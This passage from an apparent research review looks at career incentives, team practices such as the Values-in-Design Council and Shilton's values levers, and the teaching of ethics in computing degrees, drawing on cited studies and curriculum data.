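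This is consistent with the Australian result, which concerns proposals rather than people. At the success rates on the Australian curve, ten proposals from the most interdisciplinary applicant would win about 1.5 grants on average, against 2.1 for ten from a specialist. If the interdisciplinary applicant submitted fifteen, the average would be 2.2. The British data leave out rejected proposals, so they cannot show whether the researchers with several funders simply applied more often. They also cover only people who had already won grants, nearly all of them in permanent posts, and so exclude anyone who left before reaching that point.

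A researcher with two funders is not necessarily combining two fields. They might hold a medical grant for one project and an engineering grant for another, like the scientists who wrote separate papers for different fields and published more. Researchers can also win a grant within one discipline and then write papers that span several. *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact* (Park, Maity and colleagues, 2026) finds that such papers do well.

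The disagreement over citations is harder to resolve. Leahey and colleagues found that interdisciplinary work was cited more, while the British analysis found that it was cited less. The British analysis counted citations only from the first five years after publication, and there is some evidence that interdisciplinary papers gain recognition slowly.

Fini reports in *Our study shows multidisciplinarity is a risky career move* that the better interdisciplinary scientists perform, the more heavily their colleagues penalise them, because they see such scientists as a threat to the status quo. If that is right, a stronger publication record will not always protect a candidate from a sceptical committee.

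### Pressures particular to computing

None of these studies looks separately at teams of computer scientists and scholars of society. Their findings probably apply to such teams, since the fields are far apart, but the evidence on what computing adds to the penalties comes mostly from personal accounts. Majumdar and colleagues collected the largest set, interviewing 26 researchers between March and August 2025. All of them build AI for social impact, which the paper defines as systems designed with poor or neglected communities to improve those communities' lives. They were recruited through workshops and conference tracks on the subject, so every interviewee had managed to publish in it.

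Deployment was the main source of conflict. One interviewee said that a doctoral student may spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper, while peers might publish three papers a year. Maintaining the system afterwards brings even less credit. Some supervisors give the software work to master's and undergraduate students, which leaves doctoral students time to publish, but engineering remains undervalued.

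The demand for technical novelty also affects what researchers write. One interviewee recalled having to "smuggle" fieldwork into a methods paper as an application and adding improvements to the method that were not very useful. One of the study's authors had included trivial theorems to satisfy traditional reviewers.

Outside partners notice these incentives. Another interviewee said that community organisations expect researchers to come for a paper and then leave. On a wildlife project, a senior official welcomed AI, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns. That finding would be valuable in a technology assessment, but a student who needs a new algorithm to publish could work for months and have nothing to submit.

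It is unclear how much these incentives matter compared with other obstacles. Interviewees also blamed failed deployments on missing data, staff turnover and lack of money. Majumdar and colleagues work in the field and drew on their own projects. They spoke mostly to academics in richer countries and had no comparison group. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, career worries mattered much less than lack of time, but time is short partly because people need to publish.

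Reviewers can also see work across fields as falling outside computer science. In Radical AI's *How Technology Shapes Society*, a doctoral applicant who wanted to study how computer scientists build values into machine learning describes being rejected by the National Science Foundation. Three reviewers wrote positive comments, apart from one sentence that called the proposal "more of a social study than a CS project". Many good fellowship applications fail, so the sentence may not have decided the result, but it illustrates the difficulty that Xiang and colleagues describe, in which a reviewer is unsure which discipline's standards apply.

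Pay and industry money may add to the pressure, but the evidence is thin. Berkes and colleagues cite earlier findings that interdisciplinary graduates start on lower salaries and have less stable jobs. Those findings compare graduates with one another, so they do not show whether the pay gap between computing and the humanities discourages joint work. One of Majumdar's interviewees said that companies can support software that a university cannot afford to maintain. Another lost a company's attention when the company turned to generative AI after ChatGPT launched.

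The evidence on status is a little better. Leahey and colleagues found that scientists at middle-ranking universities did less interdisciplinary work than those at top- or bottom-ranked ones. They suggest that people in the middle have the most to gain by conforming. They found this pattern across the sciences, and it may not hold for computing alone.

Several large AI conferences now have special tracks for work on social impact, and Majumdar and colleagues report that reviewers for these tracks increasingly accept less technical novelty in return for practical relevance. This fits the finding that journals classed as interdisciplinary do not penalise broad topics. But the tracks mainly help computer scientists. A historian who publishes in one still has to explain the conference to a history department and still needs to publish a book.

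## What happens when social scientists and humanists join a computing project?

Some social scientists and humanists join computing teams despite the career risks, and a few have described the experience. One of the largest attempts at such joint work began in 2010, when the National Science Foundation paid engineers to redesign the internet and appointed a council of scholars to work with them.

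### The Values-in-Design Council

The internet carries data in packets, each labelled with the number of the machine it should reach. The Future Internet Architecture programme asked engineers to design a new internet from scratch. David Clark of MIT, a pioneer of the existing network, led the programme, which ran until 2016 and funded four teams with dozens of researchers from more than fifteen institutions. In one of the new designs, Named Data Networking (NDN), a computer requests data by name and accepts a copy from any machine that holds one. Machines along the way keep copies, so the design affects privacy as well as speed.

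The Values-in-Design Council, led by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, had more than twenty members from information science, law, digital media studies and science and technology studies. According to the council's brief, which Zimmer reproduces in *Values in Design of Future Internet Architecture*, they were to find where technical decisions affect values such as privacy, then help the engineers turn values into features and, where possible, test the results on users.

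The Council and the engineers met for two days about twice a year, ten times in all between 2010 and 2014 (Paris, 2018, *Time Constructs*). Usually the teams reported progress and a discussion followed. Before one meeting in Colorado, the engineers received a long list of questions, including who would be able to block communication between two willing people, whether any single organisation would control the top of a hierarchy, and which features might become scarce, as internet addresses unexpectedly had. The Council also posed scenarios, such as what it would take for protesters in Cairo's Tahrir Square to communicate anonymously, and what the implications would be.

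### Why the groups rarely connected

Even on privacy, where many Council members were experts, they and the engineers meant different things. Luke Stark, who was the Council's research assistant, describes in *Technology Ethics in Action* a 2011 meeting on privacy and security. The engineers spoke of privacy as something they could add to a network that already worked without it. Council members meant the situation ordinary users are in by default, and one pointed out that people rarely change their settings. The engineers wanted to know what mechanism to build, while the Council was describing a goal that many mechanisms could serve. Both sides called privacy important and could not see why they disagreed.

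Better definitions would have solved only part of the problem, because some engineers did not accept that privacy mattered more than speed, convenience or network security. Stark considers this a real conflict of values.

The programme's organisation made either kind of disagreement hard to work through. Few people attended every meeting, and junior researchers came and went. Each engineering team had its own project to finish and some sense of competition with the others. Contact with the Council was mostly a presentation followed by questions, so few friendships formed. The two sides also published at different speeds. In May 2012 the National Science Foundation offered extra money to place Council members inside the teams. Several members took up these positions, some more fully than others, but the large meeting remained the usual point of contact. In its own report, which Paris summarises,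 the Council also complained of the lack of a shared language and of prolonged engagement.

The engineers explained the failure differently. Lixia Zhang of the NDN team told Paris that the Council's members understood the internet only superficially, so they could not see how the new designs differed from it. Zhang consistently called them "the value-added group". Jon Peha, an engineer on another team and former chief technologist of the American communications regulator, thought that questions about privacy and competition would have come up without the Council, because Peha would have raised them. This suggests that one permanent member who knows both subjects may contribute more than twenty visitors, though few teams can find such a person.

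Stark responded by designing an exercise called Apologos, short enough to fit into a two-day meeting. People from different fields form groups of three or four and choose an everyday situation, such as a border guard searching a traveller's phone. They list the values at stake and, separately, the technical features involved. The facilitator then asks them to explain how each feature could serve one of the values. They take the least convincing pair and decide whether the value or the feature matters more. If they choose the value, they invent a better feature; otherwise, they name the value the feature really serves, even an unwelcome one. Finally, people from other groups imagine themselves in the situation and say what they would change.

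This takes about an hour. Stark reports no results from trying it, and says that it reveals conflicts between values but doesn't settle them.

### Values levers

Unlike most members of the Council, Katie Shilton, an information studies scholar, had prolonged contact with engineers. From 2007 to 2010 she worked beside 20 computer scientists and statisticians at the Center for Embedded Networked Sensing (CENS), a laboratory that built systems for collecting data with mobile phones. Shilton and Anderson (2016) recount in *Blended, not Bossy* that the developers first tried their programs on themselves, recording where they went and how they ate, slept and exercised. Once they saw what others could infer from these records, they agreed to make privacy a design principle.

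Shilton calls such a practice a values lever, meaning one that opens a discussion of values and helps the team agree on them as design criteria. Because a lever is part of the job, it can work when no ethicist is present. Other levers at CENS included working with statisticians, who made the developers think about how their data represented people, and a compulsory ethics check before anyone used the laboratory's equipment. Senior researchers had introduced the check, and had the authority and control over funds to make others take it seriously.

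Consulting users does not always have this effect. When CENS showed cyclists in Los Angeles a prototype of a route-planning program, very few mentioned privacy, though the program would record their homes, workplaces and daily journeys. Some developers concluded that cyclists did not care. But the prototype showed only the screens, not how the laboratory would store the data or how easily somebody could steal or sell it.

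In 2011 Shilton joined the NDN team, which was spread over ten campuses. *Engaging Values Despite Neutrality* (Shilton 2018) draws on three years of conference calls and twice-yearly meetings, and on interviews with 13 team members. Discussions of values were rarer and harder to start than at CENS. Shilton struggled as the Council did, so the Council's distance from the engineers cannot fully explain its difficulties.

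Part of the trouble came from the kind of system the team was building. Its members had to spend years writing the basic software before anyone could use an application, so they had nothing to try on themselves in the meantime. It was also unclear who the users were, because a network designer's immediate users are the programmers who write applications, but the eventual users are everybody in the world. The social effects also depended on future laws and business models. When Shilton drafted a paper saying that NDN would affect certain values, a senior member of the team objected that these claims were "hand-wavy" unless they said what the effect would be. The objection was fair, but nobody could say in full what the effects would be.

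Many engineers also called the network neutral, meaning that people could use it equally well for good or ill. Yet the same engineers argued heatedly about whether it would resist government surveillance. Shilton concluded that "neutral" partly stood for interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together. Internet engineers have long pursued interoperability by keeping the core of the network simple and leaving everything else to the applications. To them, building a social protection into the core meant sacrificing a value they already held. An outsider who heard "neutral" only as a denial of responsibility would have missed this objection.

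The engineers did discuss values when the work itself raised them. One researcher was studying how cars could exchange traffic reports during brief contacts. The cars could not send everything, so the researcher had to decide which data should go first, which made fairness a practical question. A staff member who had set up an office webcam to test a video application realised that the network would copy pictures of the office's high-school interns to many servers. Staff dealt with such problems by pointing their cameras at the ceiling or out of the window.

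Shilton borrows the word "praxis" for this kind of learning through experience, and thinks it describes infrastructure work better than "levers" does. The weakness of learning this way is that people notice only what affects their own lives. The team's examples included rush-hour traffic and the website of the *New York Times*, which show little about what the network would mean to a dissident or a farmer without a reliable connection.

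### Meeting in person

Shilton and Koepfler (2013), in *Making space for values*, compared how the NDN team communicated at its retreats and at a distance. The retreats encouraged people from different fields to work together, and discussions of moral values followed. Remote communication tended to prevent this. Informal contact probably accounts for much of the difference, since people on a conference call seldom get the chance to ask a basic question or talk about something off the agenda. Shilton and Anderson add that a newcomer needs months to understand a technology well enough to see where values enter it, and that the team took years to trust them at a distance.

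The comparison between CENS and NDN supports this, and because Shilton took part in both, a difference in personality is unlikely to explain the contrast. But the projects differed in more than distance. A phone program that records a person's movements raises privacy questions from the start, while a set of network rules raises them only indirectly.

The evidence on how to make up for distance is mixed. Shilton and Koepfler recommended scenarios and demonstrations, which work both in person and remotely, and Stark says the Council had some success with scenarios. But in the later analysis of the NDN team, Shilton found that scenarios often led nowhere. When one of them raised government wiretapping, a senior engineer asked how much of the burden belonged to technology and how much to the law. A demonstration that people can use themselves looks safer, if the team has something ready to demonstrate.

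### What changed in the designs

Values levers affected design most clearly at CENS, where privacy became a shared principle. The effects were smaller at NDN. The work on cars influenced later discussions of how the network should handle congestion, and a simple file-sharing program led the team to consider how to establish who was entitled to use an identity. Several senior engineers also wrote a paper with Shilton on what the design meant for policy.

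NDN's strongest protection is a digital signature that lets a computer check where a piece of data came from. The Council had no part in it. The engineers regarded the signature as a basic requirement of any modern network, but they were still struggling with the harder social question of whose signatures to trust. Neither Stark nor Shilton reports that the engineers redesigned a protocol on the Council's advice.

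Another team, building the eXpressive Internet Architecture, worked with two specialists in human-computer interaction at its university. Peter Steenkiste, one of the team's leaders, told Paris that this taught the engineers how hard it is to explain the subtler aspects of privacy to users. The practical result was a set of high school lessons in which pupils passed paper messages between boxes that stood for the network's routers. The lessons helped pupils understand online privacy but did not change the network.

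The programme may also have influenced its leader's thinking. In a draft of *Designs for an Internet*, Clark (2017) says that technology is "not center stage at all" and that much of the book concerns economic, social and political questions. Clark names the programme as an inspiration, but in the preface credits discussions among its research groups, not the Council.

The internet still runs on the protocols that the programme hoped to replace, so nobody can check whether the new designs would have treated people better. There was also no similar team without a Council for comparison. The accounts come largely from participants, and Stark and Shilton both advocate particular methods.

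### The service role, in both directions

The Council was supposed to influence the designs from the beginning, which is unusual. Cushing and colleagues call a more common arrangement the "parachute approach", a term from environmental science for researchers who drop into a place, offer general solutions and leave. The computer scientists running a project call in an ethicist or historian, often late, to advise on one aspect, and can then describe the project as interdisciplinary.

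The same thing happens to computer scientists. When a humanities project asks a computing department to build a searchable archive, the software may be valuable to historians but contain nothing new to computer science, so the person who writes it has no research question and nothing to publish. According to Cushing and colleagues, many people on both sides come away dissatisfied.

The Dutch project BRIDGE shows how partners can fall into a service role and later leave it. It aimed to help scholars explore the catalogue of the national radio and television archive, which described about 1.2 million programmes. Marc Bron, a doctoral student in computer science, worked alone for the first year before Jasmijn Van Gorp, a media scholar, joined. In *Building Bridges*, Van Gorp and Bron (2019) reconstructed what happened from their emails and three interviews with each other.

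Bron had been writing programs that linked names to information about people and places, and testing them on an artificial benchmark. The collaboration began when Bron watched Van Gorp search the catalogue while thinking aloud. Bron called this an "eye opener", because lists of names turned out to matter little to a media scholar's search. One observed search is not enough for a computer science paper, so Bron wanted an experiment with many users. Van Gorp wrote search tasks for 22 students without understanding the study's purpose, and insisted on interviewing some of them, but four interviews were too few for a humanities article. The study became a computer science paper, and Van Gorp worried about having no time for humanities research.

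They also misunderstood each other's vocabulary. Van Gorp used "keyword" to mean a word that somebody types into a search box, while Bron used it to mean a label attached to a programme in the catalogue. They took about three months to discover that Van Gorp thought a "snippet", the short summary under a search result, was a pop-up window. Some misunderstandings improved the design because the two had to define their terms.

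The balance changed when they together built a tool that showed two searches side by side. Bron had regarded a programme's genre as one catalogue field among many, but Van Gorp and other media scholars insisted that genre was central to their work. They compromised by giving genre its own tab. Van Gorp had meanwhile moved to the city where Bron worked, and they met more often. When 39 media scholars tried the new tool, it supported a wider variety of research questions.

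Unlike many digital humanities projects, BRIDGE was meant to produce research in both fields as well as a tool. Bron completed a dissertation in computer science, and Bron and Van Gorp published an interview study of how media researchers work. Neither worked only in service of the other, though Van Gorp had to adjust to the faster pace of computing. Their account covers one pair who stayed on good enough terms to write it, so it may make such collaborations look more promising than they usually are.

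### Reciprocal collaboration

Cushing and colleagues propose reciprocal collaboration as an alternative to the service role. They define it as a continuing process in which the partners write down the values they share and use them to guide the project's decisions. Its main tool is reflexivity, the habit of examining how one's own position and training affect the research. They recommend five practices:

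- Explain technical terms, and accept that no field has the universally correct definition.
- Examine how each field defines novelty, impact and a successful result.
- Agree on the most pressing research problems.
- Identify the values that bear on the use of AI in the setting concerned.
- Discuss individual habits and beliefs, since people from one field also differ from one another.

The model comes from galleries, libraries, archives and museums, many of which have worked more closely together or merged since computers made it possible to share collections online. In a survey that Cushing and colleagues cite, 46 per cent of librarians, 60 per cent of archives and 73 per cent of museum specialists reported collaborating with the other kinds of institution. Most saw their role as distinct, and some thought this was a reason to collaborate more. But a study of five merged institutions in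 Australia and New Zealand found that a merger could make people retreat into their own disciplines, especially if its purpose was to cut jobs.

The cases support parts of the proposal. Early discussion of terms would have saved Bron and Van Gorp several months. They also had to work out what each needed to publish, which is the second practice. Talking about terms was not enough for the internet engineers and the Council, who held a second meeting on privacy and security in 2015, four years after the first. Bron and Van Gorp had to agree on what a word meant to finish their tool, but most of the Council's members were not building anything with the engineers.

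It is less clear that the written list of shared values would help. In 2011 both sides might have signed a statement in favour of privacy and still disagreed about what it required. Engineers who cared more about speed might have refused to sign, which would at least have exposed the conflict, but reflexivity does not determine who would then resolve it. Museums and libraries had an easier task because they already shared the mission of giving the public access to their collections, whereas a computing team and its critics may have no such common purpose.

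The five practices also don't address who has authority or where collaborators meet. Senior researchers backed the ethics check at CENS, and Bron and Van Gorp understood each other better once they met regularly. Cushing and colleagues acknowledge that merged museums needed suitable administrative structures, but none of their practices creates them. They describe the framework as work in progress and have not yet given examples of its use.

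### Teams in companies

All these cases come from universities, where a project can take years. Companies work faster, and Stark observes that business decisions often outweigh wider social concerns. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 people in 10 organisations who had to release AI products while upholding principles of responsible AI. Both management instructions and staff initiatives could burden particular roles in ways that kept people from acting on the principles. Conflicts between principles added to these difficulties.

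Some interviewees had found their own values levers, so Shilton's idea seems to apply outside universities. But a lever only starts a discussion. An employee who raises a concern may then have to persuade a manager with a release date to meet, whereas at CENS the people who cared about ethics also controlled the equipment. Interviews like these can show what gets in people's way, but not whether teams that include social scientists release better products.

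### Do embedded scholars lose their independence?

A scholar who joins a team depends on its goodwill. An NDN project leader invited Shilton onto the team and kept defending the role to colleagues, and the National Science Foundation paid for both the network and Shilton's work on it. Someone in that position may come to share the team's hopes, or may hold back an objection for fear of losing their place. The team could also mislead others by pointing to its ethicist as proof that it has dealt with ethics, a small-scale form of ethics-washing.

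Shilton and Anderson also worry that the embedded scholar may gain too much authority. People in this role, whom they call "values advocates", tend to arrive with a list of values, often a Western one. They can become the only voice on ethics, and the team may then feel free to leave out the people who will use the technology. Shilton and Anderson therefore want advocates to work alongside users and designers rather than replace them.

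The main reply is that critics who keep their distance to stay independent can become ineffective. Council members mostly stayed outside the teams, and engineers dismissed them as people who did not understand the technology. A scholar who attended only the formal presentations would have missed the webcam and the interns. Shilton joined the team and still published an engineer's remark that early presentations had been "cheerfully derogatory towards users". She could do this partly because a university professor does not need a team's approval to publish. An employee's position can be much weaker, as Google's treatment of its Ethical AI team shows.

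Even so, a member of a team is better placed to ask how to build a system than whether to build it. Shilton, Zimmer and colleagues (2013), in *Values interventions*, describe the Council's purpose as bringing social and ethical discussion into design practice, which assumes that something will be designed. Stark wants developers to keep open the option of not releasing a technology, but a scholar whose grant would end with the project has a reason not to recommend that option.

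Outside funding can make researchers less dependent on the firms they study. CORDIS's *Values and ethics in Innovation for Responsible Technology in EUrope* describes VIRT-EU, a European project in which social scientists, humanists and computer scientists studied developers and start-ups that make internet-connected devices. The researchers relied on public money rather than on the firms, but this also left them with no say in what the firms built.

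Outsiders may also hear things that colleagues do not. Zhang was one of the engineers who wrote the policy paper with Shilton, but Paris, a doctoral student from outside the programme, recorded Zhang's doubts about the Council. A body that advises a legislature would want both an insider's knowledge of how the engineers made their choices and the judgement of someone who does not depend on the project for future invitations.

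## Can computing degrees teach students to work with other fields?

Bron, Van Gorp and Shilton all learned on the job how to work with another field. A degree could teach some of this earlier, and universities have tried several ways of doing so since the ImpactCS project of the 1990s. In the table, the partner field is the one outside computing, such as philosophy, law or history.

| Arrangement | What the partner field teaches | What the partner field learns |
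|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics course | A whole term on subjects such as privacy and bias | Little, unless the lecturer studies computing alone |
| Embedded ethics unit | One or two sessions inside a technical course | Enough about one technical topic to build a case on it |
| Jointly taught course | Its share of every topic | How the technology works, alongside the students |
| Joint degree | Its ordinary courses | Little, because only the student attends both departments |
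| Computing for SSH students | The research problems and sources | Programming and the handling of data |

### A separate course

Trystan Goetze, a philosopher, taught a compulsory course for computing students at Dalhousie University in Canada. It covered the ACM's code of ethics, moral philosophy, privacy, intellectual property, unequal access to technology and bias in computer systems. In *Integrating Ethics into Computer Science Education*, Goetze points out that a department can run such a course with one appointment, perhaps part-time, without changing its other courses.

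The drawback is that students learn about harm in one class and build systems in another, and must connect the two by themselves after they graduate. Goetze calls this arrangement multidisciplinary and thinks computing degrees should at least be interdisciplinary. The same objection applies when a lecturer asks for a paragraph on ethics in a programming assignment without teaching any ethics. Students then write something like the NeurIPS impact statements, with about as much preparation as the researchers who wrote those.

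### Harvard's embedded units

Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Embedded EthiCS*, describe how Harvard's computer scientists and philosophers tried to close that gap. While teaching two elective courses on technology and ethics, they had noticed that even students who cared about ethics forgot it once they were absorbed in a design task. They therefore decided to make ethical reasoning a habit, by putting short units into many ordinary computing courses. Each unit takes five steps:

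1. The programme assigns a philosopher to the course, either an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral researcher.
2. Before term starts, the philosopher and the course's professor choose a topic on the syllabus that raises an ethical problem. This leaves the philosopher time to learn the technical material.
3. They write case studies for one or two class sessions, and an assignment.
4. The philosopher leads the sessions, and the professor attends.
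5. Students do the assignment, which counts towards their grade, if only slightly.

In the machine learning course, the philosopher described an employer whose hiring method had a sound business reason but, because of past injustice, gave results that correlated with applicants' race. Students discussed whether this was discrimination under anti-classification theories, which define it as treating people differently because of their group, and under anti-subordination theories, which define it as practices that keep a disadvantaged group down. The class then used the distinction to examine the dispute over COMPAS and the proof that several fairness formulas cannot all hold at once. For the assignment, students designed a hiring algorithm that would affect groups less unequally and defended their choices.

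A student who has done this exercise should recognise when a disagreement about formulas is really about values. The teachers learn too. Philosophers joined the programme worried that they lacked technical knowledge, and computer scientists were reluctant to discuss ethics in front of a class. Writing the units together eased both concerns, although the two vocabularies still confused some students, and some struggled with problems that had no single correct answer.

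One philosopher can serve three or four courses a term, which is about as much work as leading two discussion sections. But a philosophy department needs its doctoral students for its own courses, so Harvard had to add postdoctoral researchers, whose salaries need funding. Outside money has helped other universities start similar work. The Responsible Computer Science Challenge, a competition that Mozilla and several other funders launched in 2018, gave grants to American universities that wanted to build ethics into their computing degrees.

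The choice of partner discipline limits what such units can teach. Grosz and colleagues reason that computer scientists know what people can build and that ethics helps them decide what they should build. Technology assessment also requires knowledge of what happens when people use a technology, which sociologists, economists and historians study. A philosopher could have led a good discussion of fairness in the health-care score without knowing that poorer patients see doctors less often even when they have insurance.

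The units also cluster in certain subjects. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, sorted Harvard's units from 2017 to 2023 by subject and found none in the standard course on the theory of computation, which covers what programs can compute and how much time and memory they need. Instructors usually explain the omission by saying that the course is too abstract, that theorems involve no values, or that there is no time. Dougherty replies that machine learning courses are just as crowded and still include ethics units, and that an instructor can spend fifteen minutes on what a theorem implies and still prove it.

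Dougherty's most useful proposal is to have students add a short note to the reductions they already write for homework in theory courses. A reduction turns one problem into another so that a solution to the second also solves the first. Someone who sells hiring software makes a similar move by treating the choice of an employee as a problem of sorting records into classes. In the note, students would imagine a real use of their reduction and name one feature it fails to preserve. Nobody asked what would be lost when cost replaced illness in the health-care score. The exercise needs no class time, but Dougherty has not yet tested it on students.

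### Teaching and studying together

The two Harvard electives that led to the embedded units go further. "Privacy and Technology" and "Intelligent Systems" have teachers from both computing and ethics, and take students from literature and policy as well as computer science. Each class holds 24 to 36 students and gets 140 to 150 applicants.

In the course "Privacy and Technology", students do exercises in technology assessment, usually in small groups. In one, they map every surveillance camera on the campus. In another, they take an invasive technology from a science-fiction film and work out which advances it would require and how soon these might come. The course aims to teach future lawyers and officials how to think about a technology, and future engineers how to recognise a threat to privacy. Students must also decide whether to address a threat by changing the design or by passing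 a new law, a choice that scholars embedded in research teams seldom get to make. Such courses are expensive because a department pays several specialists to teach a few dozen people.

Joint degrees combine computing with another subject throughout a student's education. In the University of Illinois's "CS + X" degrees, students take core courses in computing and in another subject, such as anthropology, linguistics or philosophy. The partner department teaches its usual courses, with their own questions and methods, so it does not become a service department for computing. But the departments do not need to talk to each other, so students are left to connect the two subjects themselves. Stanford opened joint majors in computer science and humanities subjects in 2014 and closed them in 2019.

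A less common approach is to teach computing to SSH students. *The Programming Historian*, a free online journal, publishes peer-reviewed lessons that teach humanities scholars tasks such as cleaning a messy data set or counting words across thousands of documents. A historian of policing who has cleaned a file of arrest records knows how many small decisions it takes to turn paper into data, and can ask a programmer about them. Such lessons meet a need that the National Research Council's workshop identified in 1997, but they don't require computer scientists to learn anything, which is the imbalance Connolly complained about.

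### What degrees require now

The professional societies ask for more than most universities provide. About once a decade, the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence issue a model curriculum. The latest, CS2023, divides computing into seventeen areas, including "Society, Ethics, and the Profession". In its summary, ACM (2024) says that societal and ethical concerns "have risen sharply".

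The hours have not risen much. The table in *Body of Knowledge* gives the area 18 of the 270 hours that every student should receive (6.7 per cent), up from 16 of 280 (5.7 per cent) in 2001. Human-computer interaction still gets 8 hours. The larger change is that each of the other sixteen areas now has its own unit on society and ethics, according to *Strategies for Operationalizing the CS2023 Society-Ethics-Profession Recommendations* (2024), so a course on databases or graphics should also cover the social side of its subject.

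ACM's *SEP* (2022), a draft of the area, suggests covering material in technical courses and also requiring one separate course, because some topics do not fit naturally into any technical course.

Accreditation rules are looser. ABET, which accredits computing degrees in the United States, requires programmes to cover the "local and global impacts of computing solutions on individuals, organizations, and society". Under its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026*, graduates must also be able to make informed judgements based on legal and ethical principles, and to apply "principles of computing and other relevant disciplines" to a complex problem. The criteria prescribe topics but let universities choose the courses. The teaching staff must between them be able to teach the whole curriculum, but none of them has to be trained in the study of society.

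An earlier version of the criteria also listed diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility among the principles that graduates should take into account, but the current version does not. In July 2026 ABET's computing commission proposed adding the responsible use of AI to the required topics and defining "professional responsibilities". CSAB, which represents computing societies within ABET, expects a final decision in autumn 2027.

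*Do I Have to Take This Class?* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines the published degree requirements of 250 computing programmes in 33 countries. Of these, 148 come from a ranking of the world's top 200 computing departments and 102 from other American research universities. The study counts a course only if its main subject is the ethical, legal, political or social side of computing.

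| | American public | American private | Other countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 106 | 39 | 105 | 250 |
| Ethics course required | 45.3% | 25.6% | 23.8% | 33.2% |
| Course offered but not required | 19.9% | 38.5% | 14.3% | 20.4% |
| No such course | 34.9% | 35.9% | 61.9% | 46.4% |

Weichert and colleagues suggest that departments outside the United States have less room in their curricula, since many of their degrees last three years and allow few optional courses. Money and prestige do not seem to help, since 14 of the 26 American universities in the top 100 offered no computing ethics course, compared with 5 of the 17 ranked between 100 and 200.

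The count leaves out embedded units such as Harvard's. Barkhuff and Zegura (2026), in *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, counted both separate courses and embedded units in a random sample of 100 American programmes, including those of small colleges, and found that 55 per cent required some ethics teaching. Weichert's numbers imply that 40 per cent of the American programmes in their sample required a separate course, so embedded teaching and the different mix of universities have to explain a gap of only 15 points. Barkhuff and Zegura also found that accredited programmes were more likely to require ethics, which suggests that even loose accreditation rules have some effect.

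Two narrower counts are less encouraging. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (2026) found AI ethics in only 83 of 955 syllabi for AI-related courses at leading American universities. In Germany, several computing faculties once created professorships in computing and society. Yet *The Place of Ethics in Computer Science Education*, by Große-Bölting, Scheppach and Mühling, found ethics largely missing from the course handbooks of 67 universities there.

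The reasons given for not teaching ethics are mostly practical. In a European survey that Weichert and colleagues cite, universities that taught no computer ethics blamed a lack of time (73 per cent), available staff (73 per cent) and expertise (50 per cent). In another survey, of about 140 instructors, 40 per cent agreed that ethics distracts students from core computing courses, though instructors with no interest in ethics probably ignored the invitation. Barkhuff told Georgia Tech that some teachers never studied ethics and that others think it brings politics into the classroom.

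### Do the units work?

Grosz and colleagues surveyed students after the sessions in Harvard's pilot, which covered fourteen courses between 2017 and 2018, and published results for nine of the courses. In each of the nine, at least 80 per cent of respondents found the session interesting, and between 73 and 100 per cent wanted to learn more about ethics in later computing courses. The item closest to a measure of learning was whether the session had helped students think more clearly about the issues, and agreement ranged from 60 per cent in the introduction to AI to 100 per cent in a course on data systems.

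These figures show that students liked the sessions, but students weren't asked the same questions beforehand, and there was no comparison group. The session is also called "the ethics guest lecture" in the survey, which is how students see a visitor's contribution, however closely the professor was involved.

Researchers at Northeastern University in Boston studied units on "values analysis" in their own computing courses. They reported in 2023 that the units had a positive effect on students' moral attitudes and that students afterwards believed they were better prepared for ethical problems. The second finding is again based on students' self-reports.

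The most informative series of studies comes from the University of Toronto. The first study ran in early 2021 in a second programming course. In weeks 8 and 12, students discussed phone apps for contact tracing during an epidemic, and each had to argue on behalf of an assigned group, such as health professionals or people who put privacy first. The researchers used six questions, worth up to 42 points in total, to measure students' interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them.

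According to Somerset's notes on the study, the average score of the 217 students who had the units rose from 28.1 to 32.4. The average of 624 students in another course at the same level, without the units, went from 27.9 to 28.2. The extra gain of 3.9 points is about two thirds of a point per question, on questions worth up to 7 points, which is a substantial change for two class sessions. However, the researchers did not assign students at random. The comparison group had more women (38 against 24 per cent) and more students whose parents had not been to university. The two groups started from almost the same score, which makes it less likely that these differences explain the result.

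Harvard's team had expected units in many courses to have a compounding effect. The second Toronto study tested something close to this by following students who took units in more than one course. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), the study again found a gain from the first unit, but students who had several units in the same term gained no more than those who had one. Scores fell between terms, and a new unit in the next term brought them back to their earlier level.

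The Toronto researchers write on the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page that a modest number of units, spread over the degree, may be enough to keep attitudes positive. This would help a department with little money. It also suggests that a unit works partly as a reminder. The fall does not prove that students learned nothing lasting, since they also forget algebra over the summer. But a scale of interest and confidence could not detect growth in skill.

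In a third Toronto study, from 2024, researchers examined whether the units had led students who went on to work placements to read more about ethics, and had helped them to recognise and deal with ethical issues at work. The results suggest that units can do all this, but the evidence again relies on students' own reports, and the researchers say that these questions need further assessment.

Students can like a unit without gaining from it. *Embedded Ethics in CS* (2025) reports surveys taken before and after a term in three courses at Virginia Tech. Students in all three praised the ethics assignments as engaging and relevant. Confidence rose in the two courses on data structures, but the paper reports no such gain in the third, a final-year project in software engineering. That course is the most like a job, and computing students might be expected to need other fields most there.

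Research on teaching ethics in computing relies on similar evidence. Brown, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Ethics in Computing*, reviewed 100 papers published up to 2022 in the ACM's education conferences and journal. Only 69 per cent evaluated the teaching, mostly through students' self-reports, course evaluations and instructors' own reflections. Many papers reported difficulty in measuring students' knowledge. Most did not define "ethics", which would have made it hard to decide what a test should contain.

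### What students do when they look for work

Abdalla and colleagues studied how students act on what they have learned when they make the first large decision of a career, where to apply for work. They surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States who were looking for jobs. To avoid attracting only people with an interest in ethics, they described the survey as a study of job preferences. Respondents first named the companies they had applied to and ranked what mattered to them. The researchers then asked about ethical concerns, and asked respondents to explain any clash between those concerns and their applications.

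Respondents ranked pay as the most important of six listed job factors, with an average rank of 2.31, where 1 is the most important. Professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09) followed, and ethical concerns came last (5.01). About two thirds of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among people who had applied to a company whose conduct worried them, 55 per cent said learning the details made them less likely to apply there.

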